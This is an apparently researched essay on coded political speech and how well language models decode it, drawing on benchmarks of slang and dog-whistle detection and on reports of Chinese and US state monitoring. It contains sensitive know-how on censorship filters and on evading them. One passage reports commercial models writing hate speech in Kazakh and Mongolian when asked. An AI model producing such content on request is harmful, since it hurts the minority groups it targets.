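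### Modern codes and how long they lasted

The meaning of recent political codes has often become public within days. In May 2021, Wang Xing, the head of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, posted a Tang dynasty poem about the emperor who burned books to prevent dissent, only for his dynasty to fall to rebels who did not read. Regulators were investigating Meituan at the time. Commentators and investors soon took the poem as criticism of the government, and the company's shares fell sharply. Wang deleted the post and said he had been thinking about business competitors.

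The same month, Palestinians and their supporters accused Facebook and Instagram of removing posts about evictions in East Jerusalem. Some started writing Arabic without the dots that distinguish many letters, so that b, t and th can all look the same. Early Arabic manuscripts often lacked dots, and fluent readers can usually work out the words from context. The press explained the practice almost immediately. Removing the dots hid the posts only from software, and developers can train software to read such text by deleting the dots from ordinary Arabic and using the result as training data.

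In November 2022, protesters in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many blamed Covid restrictions for the deaths. The sheets stood for what the protesters couldn't say, and the police and the foreign press understood them at once. Police detained some of the protesters. Earlier that year, Russian police had detained people who held up blank signs after the invasion of Ukraine.

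"Music festival," a code for the 2025 Los Angeles protests, was just as transparent, though the people using it may have had no censorship to evade. None of these codes stayed secret for long. They let people take part in a conversation, and some gave them an innocent explanation if challenged.

Authorities can respond by suppressing ordinary words. Tarnmoor's *Red Sunset Mother* (2014), a blog post, lists three that Myanmar's military rulers suppressed. "Red" suggested communism, "sunset" was unwelcome because the dictator Ne Win's name was associated with sunrise, and "mother" was a nickname for the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. A system that could tell when "mother" referred to her would let a government censor more narrowly.

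### What models make of closed groups

The best evidence on how models handle a closed group's vocabulary comes from extremist forums. For *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two public forums: Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

One post on Incels reads "the movie is about normies roping and mentalcels going ER". "Roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. The model Llama 3.3 translated the post as saying the movie was about average people forming romantic relationships and isolated intellectuals in emotional distress. A moderator relying on this translation would miss the references to suicide and mass murder.

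The researchers tested whether models could recognize in-group words and whether they could define them. For the recognition test, a program picked out 3,050 candidate words per forum, and an expert on each group decided which were in-group language. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 0.80 on Incels and 0.64 on Stormfront. Much of the difference came from the way incels build words, by attaching pieces such as "-cel" and "-maxx" to other words. The best score on Incels fell to 0.71 when the researchers excluded words containing the most common of these pieces.

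In the second test, Llama 3.3 defined 300 in-group words from each forum, and experts checked the answers. Given only the word and an explanation of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. With ten posts containing the word, it got 90.3% right. The longer prompt also named the forum and its ideology, so the posts don't account for all of the improvement, but adding them to a prompt that already had this information helped substantially.

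On Stormfront, the model reached only 73.5% with ten posts, and most of the benefit came from the first post. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's vocabulary relies more on acronyms and symbols. For example, "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", a meaning nobody could work out from seeing the term used. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" is a transphobic joke on one of the forums, but all ten posts the model received were about actual helicopters.

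Examples were less useful for recognizing in-group words. With examples, most models caught more in-group words but also flagged more ordinary ones. The researchers think the models treated a post's origin on an extremist forum as a sign that its words were extremist.

The tests used open models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But the forums differ from dissident speech in ways that a better model doesn't remove:

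- The two forums supplied millions of public posts, so finding ten uses of a word was easy. A dissident phrase may appear a few times before someone deletes it.
- Incels use jargon mainly to show that they belong. The experts even judged each word by whether it would make them suspect that a stranger was a member. A dissident wants to avoid exactly that suspicion.
- "Mentalcel" is conspicuous in any text. Akhmadulina's "executed" is an ordinary word in an ordinary place.

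Developers often remove toxic text from training data, which may have left language models with little knowledge of extremist slang. They have less reason to remove poems or news about protests, so models may have more knowledge of dissidents' references than of incel slang.

### One phrase, two uses

Dog whistles are closer to Aesopian language because they consist of ordinary words. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, even older language models recognized and defined them more accurately than the average crowd worker. The test used 100 short texts, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers could tell whether one was present 67% of the time, and GPT-4 could do so 85% of the time without examples. The workers picked the right definition from a list in 47% of cases. The best model, a version of Gemini that had been given examples, gave the right definition in 74%.

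To give models more help, the researchers then supplied a dog whistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used it in the coded sense. They repeated each request up to five times and kept only the labels that never changed. With this filter, GPT-4's precision on coded uses reached 96%, but it missed more of them. The test had only 124 sentences and 13 dog whistles.

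Using the same method with three repetitions, GPT-4 sorted more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* presents the 16,550 passages that GPT-4 labelled as coded, which cover 298 dog whistles. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85% were labelled correctly, or 89% if they also counted coded meanings missing from their glossary.

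In most of the remaining errors, the model identified the word's meaning correctly. In 2001, for example, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned Congress of fears in the Muslim world that America's "terrorist campaign" would become a war on Islam. According to the researchers, she invoked the association between Muslims and terrorism to criticize it. The model found the coded meaning but attributed it to the wrong person. A system that punished coded uses would have punished her along with the people she was criticizing.

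### When deniability protects a speaker

People who use double meanings often count on being able to deny the second one. For the denial to work as a legal defense, several things have to be true:

1. The words have an innocent meaning that the speaker could plausibly have intended.
2. The accuser has to prove that the speaker intended the other meaning.
3. The accuser has no other evidence of what the speaker intended.
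4. Somebody independent of the accuser decides whether the proof is good enough.

Strauss argues that the burden of proof favors the writer. A censor who objects to an ambiguous sentence has to show that the author wrote it on purpose. To do that, the censor must prove that the author is a good writer and was writing as well as usual that day, which is difficult because even Homer has lapses. Strauss concludes that a careful writer of normal intelligence can beat the cleverest censor, but only while persecution stays "within the bounds of legal procedure". That condition fails where police can detain someone for holding a blank sign without having to prove what it meant.

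Officials who don't have to prove that a text has a second meaning may reject anything that could have one. Loseff opens his book with a scene from Gogol's "The Nose" in which a newspaper clerk is wary of a customer's odd advertisement. The previous week the paper had printed a harmless-looking notice about a runaway black poodle, and "the poodle" turned out to mean the treasurer of some institution.

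A platform's threshold for removing a post serves as a burden of proof. If a model estimates a 60% probability that an ambiguous post breaks a rule, a platform with a 50% threshold will remove it, and one with a 95% threshold will leave it up. The writer's denial counts only if there is an appeal and somebody considers it.

Language models also make other evidence of intent easier to find. A prosecutor trying to show that a clumsy sentence was deliberate would once have had to read everything else the author had written, but a model can compare the sentence with all her posts. The comparison might show that the wording is unusual for her, though she could still have written it by accident.

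Deniability can also protect speakers outside court, even when it fools no one. Scott describes arsonists in eighteenth-century France who threatened rich farmers with phrases such as "I will light your pipe". Everyone understood the threat, but the euphemism left the arsonists "an avenue of retreat". It also let the farmer pretend not to have heard a threat, since no one had challenged him openly. A better decoder would not remove this protection, because the meaning was never secret. The protection lasts as long as the stronger side would rather avoid a confrontation.

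Ironic praise is deniable only if its literal meaning is plausible. A user who congratulates the government on a failed policy can insist that he meant it. If many loyal citizens post the same congratulations in earnest, a censor will find it hard to tell him apart from them, and a strict one will punish loyal people too. But the excuse won't be believable if the policy has failed so obviously that nobody praises it sincerely. Punishing the praise also implies that praising the policy is absurd, which may embarrass a prosecutor in open court, but a platform can delete the post without giving a reason.

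Silence can be risky even though it contains no words, because its meaning comes entirely from the situation. Carrying blank paper is ordinary in an office, but at a protest people will take it as a statement. Silence is also conspicuous wherever people are expected to speak or perform. Scott counts failing to stand for the American national anthem as a public act of repudiation.

Silence protects people better when the authorities need them to talk. In one English case that Scott recounts, a blacksmith was accused of breaking a dam built to make a fish pond, and the prosecution couldn't find a witness within five miles. The neighbors' silence helped him because the court needed testimony, but it would not have helped against a landlord who could punish him on suspicion.

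## Whether models learn new code words faster than people coin them

Loseff thought that writers would always stay ahead of the censor because their devices look different each time. Against software, this depends on how quickly a filter learns new code words. People can use a word freely for a month if the filter takes that long to learn it, but a word is hardly worth inventing if the filter learns it in an hour.

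Before a filter can act on a new code word, someone has to coin it, other people have to start using it, and the filter's operator has to notice it, decode it and update the filter. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly with words that nobody coined to hide anything:

| Stage | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Coining | New words in Korean newspapers; nicknames that one Chinese platform's moderators found | Code words that nobody outside the group has found |
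| Spreading | Searches and tweets for new words, many of them well known | How soon a code word reaches its intended readers |
| Noticing | Share of known dog whistles that a program finds in a collection of posts | How many days or uses pass before it finds one |
| Decoding | Share of new words that models can define | The same share for words coined to hide a meaning |
| Updating | Months between a model's training cutoff and its release | How long platforms take to add a term to a list or prompt |

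The closest thing to a measurement of how long the whole process takes comes from Weibo in 2012, where Zhu, Phipps and colleagues tracked a look-alike for "Celestial Empire". It survived for more than three weeks before the site suddenly purged it.

### How many terms people coin

A China Digital Times article, reproduced in Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* (2022), cites leaked documents from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and reports that the site's moderators discovered 546 nicknames for Xi Jinping in two months. VICE's *'Adolf Xitler' Among 500 Banned Nicknames for China's President* gives the number as 564, but also counts other sensitive terms about Xi. It dates the two months to 2020. VICE could not verify the document.

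Either number is about nine nicknames a day for one politician. But this is the rate at which moderators found the nicknames, and people may have coined many of them years earlier. One seems to play on "Steamed Bun Xi", which dates from Xi's visit to a Beijing restaurant in 2013.

Many of the nicknames are also variants of each other. China Digital Times translated ten versions of "Foreskin Xi", each of which replaces the character for Xi's surname with another that sounds like it. Such variants take almost no effort to produce, like the respelled hashtags on Instagram, but a program such as C2TU could match all ten to the original through its homophone graph. "The Driving-in-Reverse Emperor", which mocks Xi for taking China backwards, took more thought, and a homophone graph would not help a program decode it.

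Ordinary vocabulary grows more slowly. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of new words that Korean lexicographers compile from newspapers every year. The lists for 2020 to 2024 contain 1,785 words, about one a day. They leave out most coded speech because the lexicographers discard words that appear only once and expressions specific to a particular group.

### How long terms last

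Many new words fade quickly. *Neologisms are epidemic* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examined Google searches for the ninety most influential Chinese neologisms of 2008 to 2016. Searches for most of them rose rapidly and then decayed, a pattern the researchers modelled like an epidemic. Searches probably exaggerate the decline in use, since people stop looking up a word once they know what it means.

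Other words stay in use for years. In *Social Networks of Lexical Innovation*, Würschinger (2021) followed 99 neologisms on Twitter from 2006 to 2018. Some never caught on, some were tied to a passing topic, some kept coming back, and some became established. He chose the sample to cover all these outcomes, so it can't show how common each outcome is.

Short-lived terms are easy to overlook. *The Road to Success* (2018), a study of slang on Reddit, included only terms that people had used at least ten times in a community. A code word that five friends use for a weekend would not qualify, even though a filter is less likely to learn it than any of the terms in the study.

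Words that strangers use to find something tend to last. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) identifies online gambling as the clearest case of rapid vocabulary turnover in Chinese web text. Names such as "Sun City" came and went, while "casino" and "lottery results" persisted. Gambling sites can change their names often but presumably keep the generic words because customers search for them.

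Censorship shortens a coded term's life and makes its replacement harder to understand. According to China Digital Times, as censors caught older nicknames for Xi Jinping, people replaced them with more obscure ones. In May 2023, people began to write his name as three arrows, ↗↘↗, for the tones of its three syllables. The same tones fit the name of his wife, Peng Liyuan, and the Chinese name for Voldemort. Some readers understood the arrows immediately, and others had to ask for an explanation.

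The arrows then led to "N", whose three strokes look a little like them, and to "n-butane", a chemical whose structural diagram looks like a stretched N. A reader who missed the arrows is unlikely to understand "n-butane". Whenever people replace a code word, their own readers have to learn the new one too, so the change gains time only if those readers learn it before the filter does.

### Noticing a new term

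New words with unfamiliar spellings are the easiest to notice, because software can compare them with a dictionary. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, built a program that collects new Korean words this way. It searched 12.8 million documents, along with snippets from web searches, for three kinds of evidence:

- forms that follow a common pattern for building new words
- phrases that introduce a word, such as "the neologism X"
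- words and combinations missing from its record of known vocabulary

This produced 3.9 million candidates, including names and typing errors. The program ranked them by their similarity to known neologisms and passed the top 2,000 to language models, which checked each one against dated examples. Only 19% of those 2,000 were real neologisms. A human judge agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 200 words that the models had accepted.

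The screening was accurate, but the program never examined most of the candidates. It also looked only for new word forms. Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings, as did Lee and colleagues, because it is hard to tell when a new meaning became established. Such a search would never find a code word like "accountant".

To find such words, a program has to look at how people use them. *Making FETCH! Happen* describes a test of this ability and a program, EarShot, that attempts it. The researchers took lists of known dog whistles, gave the program 20% of them as a starting point, and measured how many of the other 80% it could find in a collection of posts. EarShot works in three steps:

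1. It converts every post into a vector, a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. For each post that contains one of the starting dog whistles, it finds the most similar other post.
3. It extracts candidate dog whistles from these similar posts. In the broad version, a language model lists all the dog whistles it finds. In the cautious version, a classifier or language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program then picks the most important words from the rest.

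The researchers tried it on three collections. The first had about 16,000 Reddit posts that GPT-4 had identified as containing a dog whistle. The second had about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third had 7 million tweets, 1 million of which contained a term from the list of dog whistles.

They scored the results by F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person would have to review the candidates:

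F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table shows the best result for each version:

| Posts | Version of EarShot | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Cautious | 14.9% | 13.5% | 0.15 |
| Reddit | Broad | 20.3% | 56.3% | 0.23 |
| Gab | Cautious | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0.06 |
| Gab | Broad | 3.0% | 13.6% | 0.04 |
| Twitter | Cautious | 10.0% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
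| Twitter | Broad | 0.9% | 60.3% | 0.01 |

Older methods, which didn't use large language models, reached at most 0.06 on any of the collections.

Judging by the percentages for Twitter, the cautious version proposed about 20 terms and found 2 of 136 hidden dog whistles. The broad version found 82 but proposed roughly 8,700 terms, so a moderator would have to check more than 100 terms for each correct one. Finding dog whistles in a real feed would be harder still, because far fewer than one in seven posts would contain one.

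EarShot is probably somewhat better than these scores suggest, because real dog whistles counted as errors if they were missing from the researchers' list. The researchers found several of these when they checked the results by hand, including "Wakanda", the fictional African country in *Black Panther*, which some Gab users wrote in place of a racial slur. The language models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024. On the other hand, their training data may have included the list of dog whistles.

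Newer dog whistles were harder to find. EarShot had trouble with "jogger", which racists adopted in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. But it also missed "Willie Horton", which dates from 1988, so novelty can't be the only problem. The researchers also blame ambiguity, because many of these phrases have innocent uses.

EarShot depends on a starting list of known terms because it looks for new ones in posts that resemble posts containing those terms, such as when a group replaces a code word but keeps talking about the same things. If people start to disguise a new subject, the operator may have no known term to start with. The test also did not measure timing, because the program received each collection all at once.

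### Decoding it

Tests of whether models understand new words go out of date quickly. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) used English neologisms mostly from 2020 to 2023 and predicted that newer models would learn them. Another 2024 test, SLANG, used 408 entries from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary. According to Kim and colleagues, these entries were newer than the models' training cutoffs.

Kim and colleagues dated all 4,271 words in their collection so they could compare older and newer words for each of 21 models. Given only the word, the commercial models defined 35% of the words from before their cutoff and 11% of those from after it.

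Models also do poorly on words that appeared just before their training cutoff. In a comparison of five models, each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Some other models did much worse, including Solar Pro 4, a Korean model, which defined 1%.

Models define recent words less accurately partly because people have had less time to write about them. But even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for how often each word appeared in their documents, recent models' accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points for each year of a word's age. Those documents only roughly reflect the models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a cutoff of February 2026, correctly defined 69% of the words collected online from 2020, 42% of those from 2025 and 26% of those from 2026.

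A single sentence containing the word helped a great deal. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on words from after its cutoff from 19.5% to 41.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 11.2% to 41.8%. The scores with a sentence cover fewer words, because the researchers didn't have a suitable sentence for every word. The following table compares the same words throughout and adds a test in which the models could search the web:

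| Model | New words tested | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

The test used so few words that the scores for one sentence could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. The scores also include only definitions that another language model judged fully correct. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol partly defined another 23% of the words, which might be enough for a moderator. All the models ran with reasoning set low or turned off, so they could probably do better with more reasoning.

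Even with search, all three models failed to define the same nine of the 46 words that were too new for them. At least one model could define two of these nine from a sentence containing the word.

The test also favors search, because Kim and colleagues could include only words with a dated record in print or online. A code word coined yesterday may have no page explaining it. The model would then have to work out the meaning from posts that use the word, as Llama 3.3 did when it defined most incel slang with the help of ten example posts.

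A model may not need a full definition to moderate a post. In another task, Kim and colleagues removed a new word from a sentence and asked the models to choose it from four options. The commercial models were right 83% of the time for words that appeared after their cutoff. They could evidently infer from the sentence roughly what kind of word belonged there, although choosing from a list is easier than explaining a word.

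Opaque words, whose parts don't reveal their meaning, are much harder for models to define. Among colloquial words from before its cutoff, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 57% of the transparent ones but only 5% of the opaque ones. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 78% and 30%, respectively. Opaque words are closer to coded speech, because a writer who wants to keep outsiders from guessing a word's meaning would avoid a transparent one.

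Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in newspaper words. GPT-5.4's definitions scored 7.49 out of 10 when it was given only the word and 8.69 when it was also given an example of the word's use. Models did worse on newer words, but the decline was smaller with an example. The scale also rewards fluent writing, so 7.49 doesn't mean three quarters of the definitions were right.

A public explanation doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a word. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms taken from online dictionaries, wikis and other websites that defined them. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, could define 68% from the word alone, and GPT-5.1 could define 51%. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all failed on the same 1,058 words, or 22%. Examples helped with many of these, but some were still too hard with three examples. The models answered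 without reasoning first. Two of the five researchers work for Xiaohongshu, so at least one large platform is interested in the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the models 377 homophone substitutions, each with some context, and asked for the original words. GPT-5.1 recovered 57% and Kimi-K2.5 recovered 68%. On tasks that asked for the original wording, many answers marked wrong had the right meaning in different words, which would still be good enough for moderation.

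Unlike the Korean tests, CNeo-Bench includes old words with new meanings, such as "fish farming" for keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 could define 55% of these. Asked to pick which of four sentences used the new meaning, it was right 96% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, could define only 28% but still chose correctly 87% of the time. Apparently, a model can detect that a word is out of place even when it can't define the new meaning. But the test supplied the word to examine and the fact that exactly one sentence used it in a new way, which is information a moderation system doesn't have.

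People used these Korean and Chinese words openly and had no reason to hide what they meant. Models would probably do worse on words whose users avoid explaining them.

### Updating the filter

Training a new model is the slowest way to update a filter. Kim and colleagues list the training cutoff and release dates of nine commercial models from 2025 and 2026. The gap between these dates ranged from two months, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to eleven, for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The training data keeps getting older for as long as a platform uses the same model.

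An operator can avoid this delay by adding the term to a keyword list or to the model's prompt. The leaked Xiaohongshu documents describe a quick manual version of this. According to VICE, moderators took keywords from posts they had deleted and searched the site again for those words.

Giving a model a glossary introduces new errors, because the model still has to decide whether a listed word has its special meaning in a particular post. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to identify the slang in a Reddit post, given a full glossary of the community's slang. The researchers added a separate cleaning step to reduce false positives.

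An operator could also try to guess new terms before people coin them. Kim and colleagues simulated communities in which real Korean words had emerged. Four copies of a model played community members and discussed the same situation. They were given a description of the concept but not the word. GPT-5.6 Sol's groups arrived at the same word as people had, or nearly the same, in 9 of 19 cases, though the model couldn't define any of those words when asked. It helped that the instructions listed common ways of forming Korean words. A censor using this method would have to know in advance what people will want to disguise, and would get many wrong guesses.

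### What a delay is worth

If people coin new terms at a steady rate and keep using them, the number that a filter can't yet read is

unread terms = new terms per day × delay in days

Suppose people coin 60 terms a month, or two a day. If the filter takes 30 days to learn each one, there are about 60 it can't yet recognize at any time, compared with about two if it takes one day.

The average can hide a few difficult terms that matter more than all the others. Suppose the filter learns 70% of the terms in a day and needs 30 days for the rest. The number unread is then

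0.7 × 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 × 30 ≈ 19

Of these 19, 18 are the difficult ones. Speeding up the easy cases further would make almost no difference.

A filter can miss a term completely if people abandon it before the filter learns it. If each term lasts five days and the filter needs 30 days to learn it, only ten unlearned terms are in use at any time, but the filter never catches any of them.

These calculations count terms, and most terms have few users. In another illustration, the total number of uses of a term starts at one and doubles every day. It reaches ten in log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 days and a million in about 20 days. Suppose the filter starts to recognize the term some time after the tenth use:

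| Delay after the tenth use | Total uses by then |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 |
| 7 days | 1,280 |
| 14 days | about 164,000 |

A model that needs ten examples could therefore have them long before the term reaches a mass audience, even if the term spreads more slowly. If total uses doubled every week, the term would reach ten uses in 23 days and a million in 140 days. At any constant rate of doubling, reaching the tenth use takes one sixth as long as reaching the millionth.

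However, the operator has to find those ten uses first. In 2012, Weibo users posted about 100 million messages a day. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of plain posts, it would flag about 10 million innocent messages a day, and ten uses of a new code word would be hard to find among them. The operator would need a better clue, such as a sudden rise in a word's use, a complaint from another user, or someone asking what the word means.

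### Who still gains time

Changing only a word's spelling or sound does the least to help people avoid detection, because a language model can often understand a new variant without an update. A variant helps only if the model is bad at recognizing that kind of disguise or the platform still relies on keywords.

A new term gives creators with a mass audience a little time before models learn it, but few viewers understand it at first. A model with web search is likely to learn the term from public explanations before most viewers do, although the platform may not act on what the model detects.

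Political satirists can keep replacing their terms, as Xi's critics do. Each new term delays detection but loses readers who don't follow the jokes closely. A persecuted group that needs a stable name for itself is in a worse position, because a name used for years can end up in the training data of several generations of models.

A small group with a short-lived purpose gains the most. If twenty people use an ordinary phrase for tonight's meeting place, they may need to keep its meaning secret for only a few hours, which is less time than a filter would take to learn it. They might use the phrase fewer than ten times, nobody has to explain it online, and EarShot would have no known code word to start from.

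## How governments use language models to find veiled speech

Language models can decode a good deal of coded speech, but that doesn't show that any government uses them to do so. The evidence of government use comes from leaks, procurement notices, job advertisements and sales material. Most of it concerns China, and much of it describes plans rather than working systems.

### A dataset on an unsecured server

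The best-known leak is a dataset of about 300 gigabytes that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server in China. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) summarizes a March 2025 report on the dataset by the news site TechCrunch. TechCrunch found 133,000 examples, whose targets included political satire, corruption, Taiwanese politics and labor disputes. It also found instructions to flag historical analogies about current politicians. One example used the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which describes followers who desert a leader once he loses power. A keyword filter would miss it unless someone had banned the proverb itself.

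China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) quotes the prompt that came with each article. The prompt instructs the model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and to assign the article to one of 38 categories. The categories range from sports and culture to politics, and military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. When the researchers pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned a category in a machine-readable format.

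Most of this work is sorting texts by subject. A model can correctly label an article as being about Taiwan without decoding anything, but it has to notice a second meaning to recognize satire. Neither TechCrunch nor China Media Project measured how often a model recognized satire. The texts were also articles, from state media announcements to opinion pieces by independent accounts, which give a model far more context than a one-line post.

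Nobody has established who built the dataset. The server had a link to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source, or whether regulators had dictated the categories. It is also unclear whether the system ever ran on live content. Classifiers are usually trained on labelled articles, so the language model may only have been preparing data for a smaller and cheaper program. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley. He predicted that a model trained on such instructions "would significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state control.

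A leak from the Chinese security firm TopSec, made public a month earlier, contains work logs, so it is better evidence of work actually done. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the American firm SentinelOne studied more than 7,000 lines of logs and code and concluded that TopSec was probably helping to censor the internet. We learn more from this about private contractors than about language models.

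A simple filter can produce censorship that looks intelligent. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality", and the colleague never received it. Another user tried the same phrase, and WeChat blocked that too. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites this as an example of control by powerful AI, but adding one phrase to a keyword list would have had the same effect.

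### Chinese campaigns and rules

In October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign against irregular language online. They singled out distortions of the sound, shape and meaning of characters, invented slang, and the abuse of veiled expressions. Officials said the campaign was meant to promote correct Chinese and protect children.

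A rule that makes irregular Chinese spelling an offence helps censors, because a platform can delete a homophone without working out what it stands for, and an innocent explanation no longer protects the writer. The law on standard Chinese may have a similar effect. Tan, an Australian writer on China, notes that a revision in January 2026 promoted standard Mandarin in online publications.

The most explicit recent instruction on detection appeared in September 2026. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that authorities in Beijing had directed platforms to upgrade their review systems to better detect new variants of banned material. The order implies that the existing systems were missing some. However, it was part of a campaign against AI-generated falsehoods, vulgar content and impersonation. Xinhua doesn't define "variants", and the improvements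 it lists concern manipulated faces, cloned voices and samples of known violations. The campaign had removed 5.61 million items by then, but that total doesn't show how many contained coded words.

Regulations in force since August 2024 also require platforms to detect cyberbullying, keep a library of typical cases, and combine AI with human review. Draft rules from July 2026 would again require detection. The library helps more with familiar insults than with new ones, such as a nickname classmates invented last week.

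### Minority languages

A post in Tibetan or Uyghur may get past a Chinese-language model even if its author did not try to hide anything. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, attributes this to the small market. Of China's 1.4 billion people, about 12 million are Uyghur, 6 million are Tibetan, 6 million are Mongolian and 1.7 million are Korean, and not all of them read their group's language. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to train good models for these languages, and most commercial models, including DeepSeek, handle them poorly.

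The state is paying for the work instead. In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. The laboratory says on its website that its goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would monitor posts, track topics and give early warning. The researchers plan to analyze pictures, emoticons and video as well as text, and to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, some of which have Uyghur, Mongolian or Tibetan speakers.

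These are research aims, and Ryan and colleagues conclude only that the government is developing such systems and has begun to test some. A September 2025 procurement notice gives firmer evidence that a model exists. In it, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to Huawei servers. The notice doesn't show that anyone used the model to read posts, and companies were still advertising for human reviewers who could read Tibetan and Uyghur.

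The legal demand for such monitoring has grown since. Wei (2026), comparing drafts in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, reports that the law was adopted on 12 March 2026, with effect from 1 July. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, point to Article 31, which creates a duty to delete and report content, and Article 52, which requires local governments to strengthen early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards". They argue that only AI could do the work of enforcement on this scale, but that it is worse at policing minority languages than most observers assume. The commercial models they tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. They think the state has made progress in collecting minority-language data, but that these models haven't benefited from it.

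Their test is indirect evidence about surveillance because it measured whether a chatbot refuses a request, and a model that fails to refuse might still classify a post correctly. The laboratory's own models, which outsiders can't test, may also be better than commercial ones.

A language with few speakers can still have a good model. *Deepzang*, by the advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet, describes Melong.ai, a system developed by the Tibetan scholar Geshe Monlam. After upgrades in late 2025, it reportedly did better than Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek on Tibetan tasks. China has blocked access to it. But interpreting coded speech in Tibetan would be harder than reading ordinary Tibetan, and none of these projects has published results on it.

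### Requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI has learned about some monitoring projects because people working on them asked ChatGPT for help. In February 2025, it reported banning accounts that had used the chatbot to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. According to the sales material, the tool searched X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for discussion of China, including calls to attend human rights protests in Western countries, and sent reports to Chinese authorities. The tool seems to have run on another company's model, possibly Meta's Llama, which anyone can download.

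A second report followed in October 2025. One user, who mentioned a government client, had asked for help planning a "probe" that would scan foreign platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs.

The requests show what these users wanted to build or sell, but not that a Chinese agency bought the tools or that the tools worked as advertised. Most of the monitoring concerned Western platforms, where people can criticize China in plain words. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, recommends that Chinese users of those platforms speak plainly. He argues that if they copy the wordplay common inside China, they give the censors more examples to train on. But tools like these can easily find plain criticism, because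 it needs no decoding.

### American visa checks

The United States screens the posts of people who want to enter or stay in the country. In January 2012, border officers in Los Angeles mistook slang for a threat and detained Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America". He explained that he meant partying, but the officers sent him and his companion home.

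The government later tried to automate some of this work. In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sought software that could predict from public information, including social media, whether a visa applicant would commit crimes or contribute to society. More than fifty computer scientists and other experts wrote that no such method existed. ICE dropped the idea the following year and planned to hire people to do the monitoring instead.

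Since 2019, most US visa applicants have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was beginning to use AI to find student visa holders whose posts appeared to support Hamas. That June, the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public.

Such a search soon encounters coded speech. Many people post a watermelon emoji to show support for Palestinians, because the fruit has the colors of the Palestinian flag. A model can detect that meaning, but supporting Palestinians is different from supporting Hamas, and some people who post the emoji are only writing about fruit. The State Department did not disclose which system it used or how often the system was wrong.

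### Acting on weak evidence

Officials can sometimes act on a suspicion without proving it. American courts, for example, rarely review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. Ryan and colleagues note that users in China have no formal way to appeal when a platform removes a post or restricts an account. Whoever makes the decision will probably get in more trouble for missing a dangerous post than for stopping a harmless one, and so has reason to act on even an unreliable warning.

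A warning can also lead to human review rather than a penalty. If a model flags 1,000 posts and 70 are really coded, its precision is 7%. That would be a very poor basis for arrests, but the list may be quite useful to a reviewer, who could check it in 20 minutes at 50 posts a minute.

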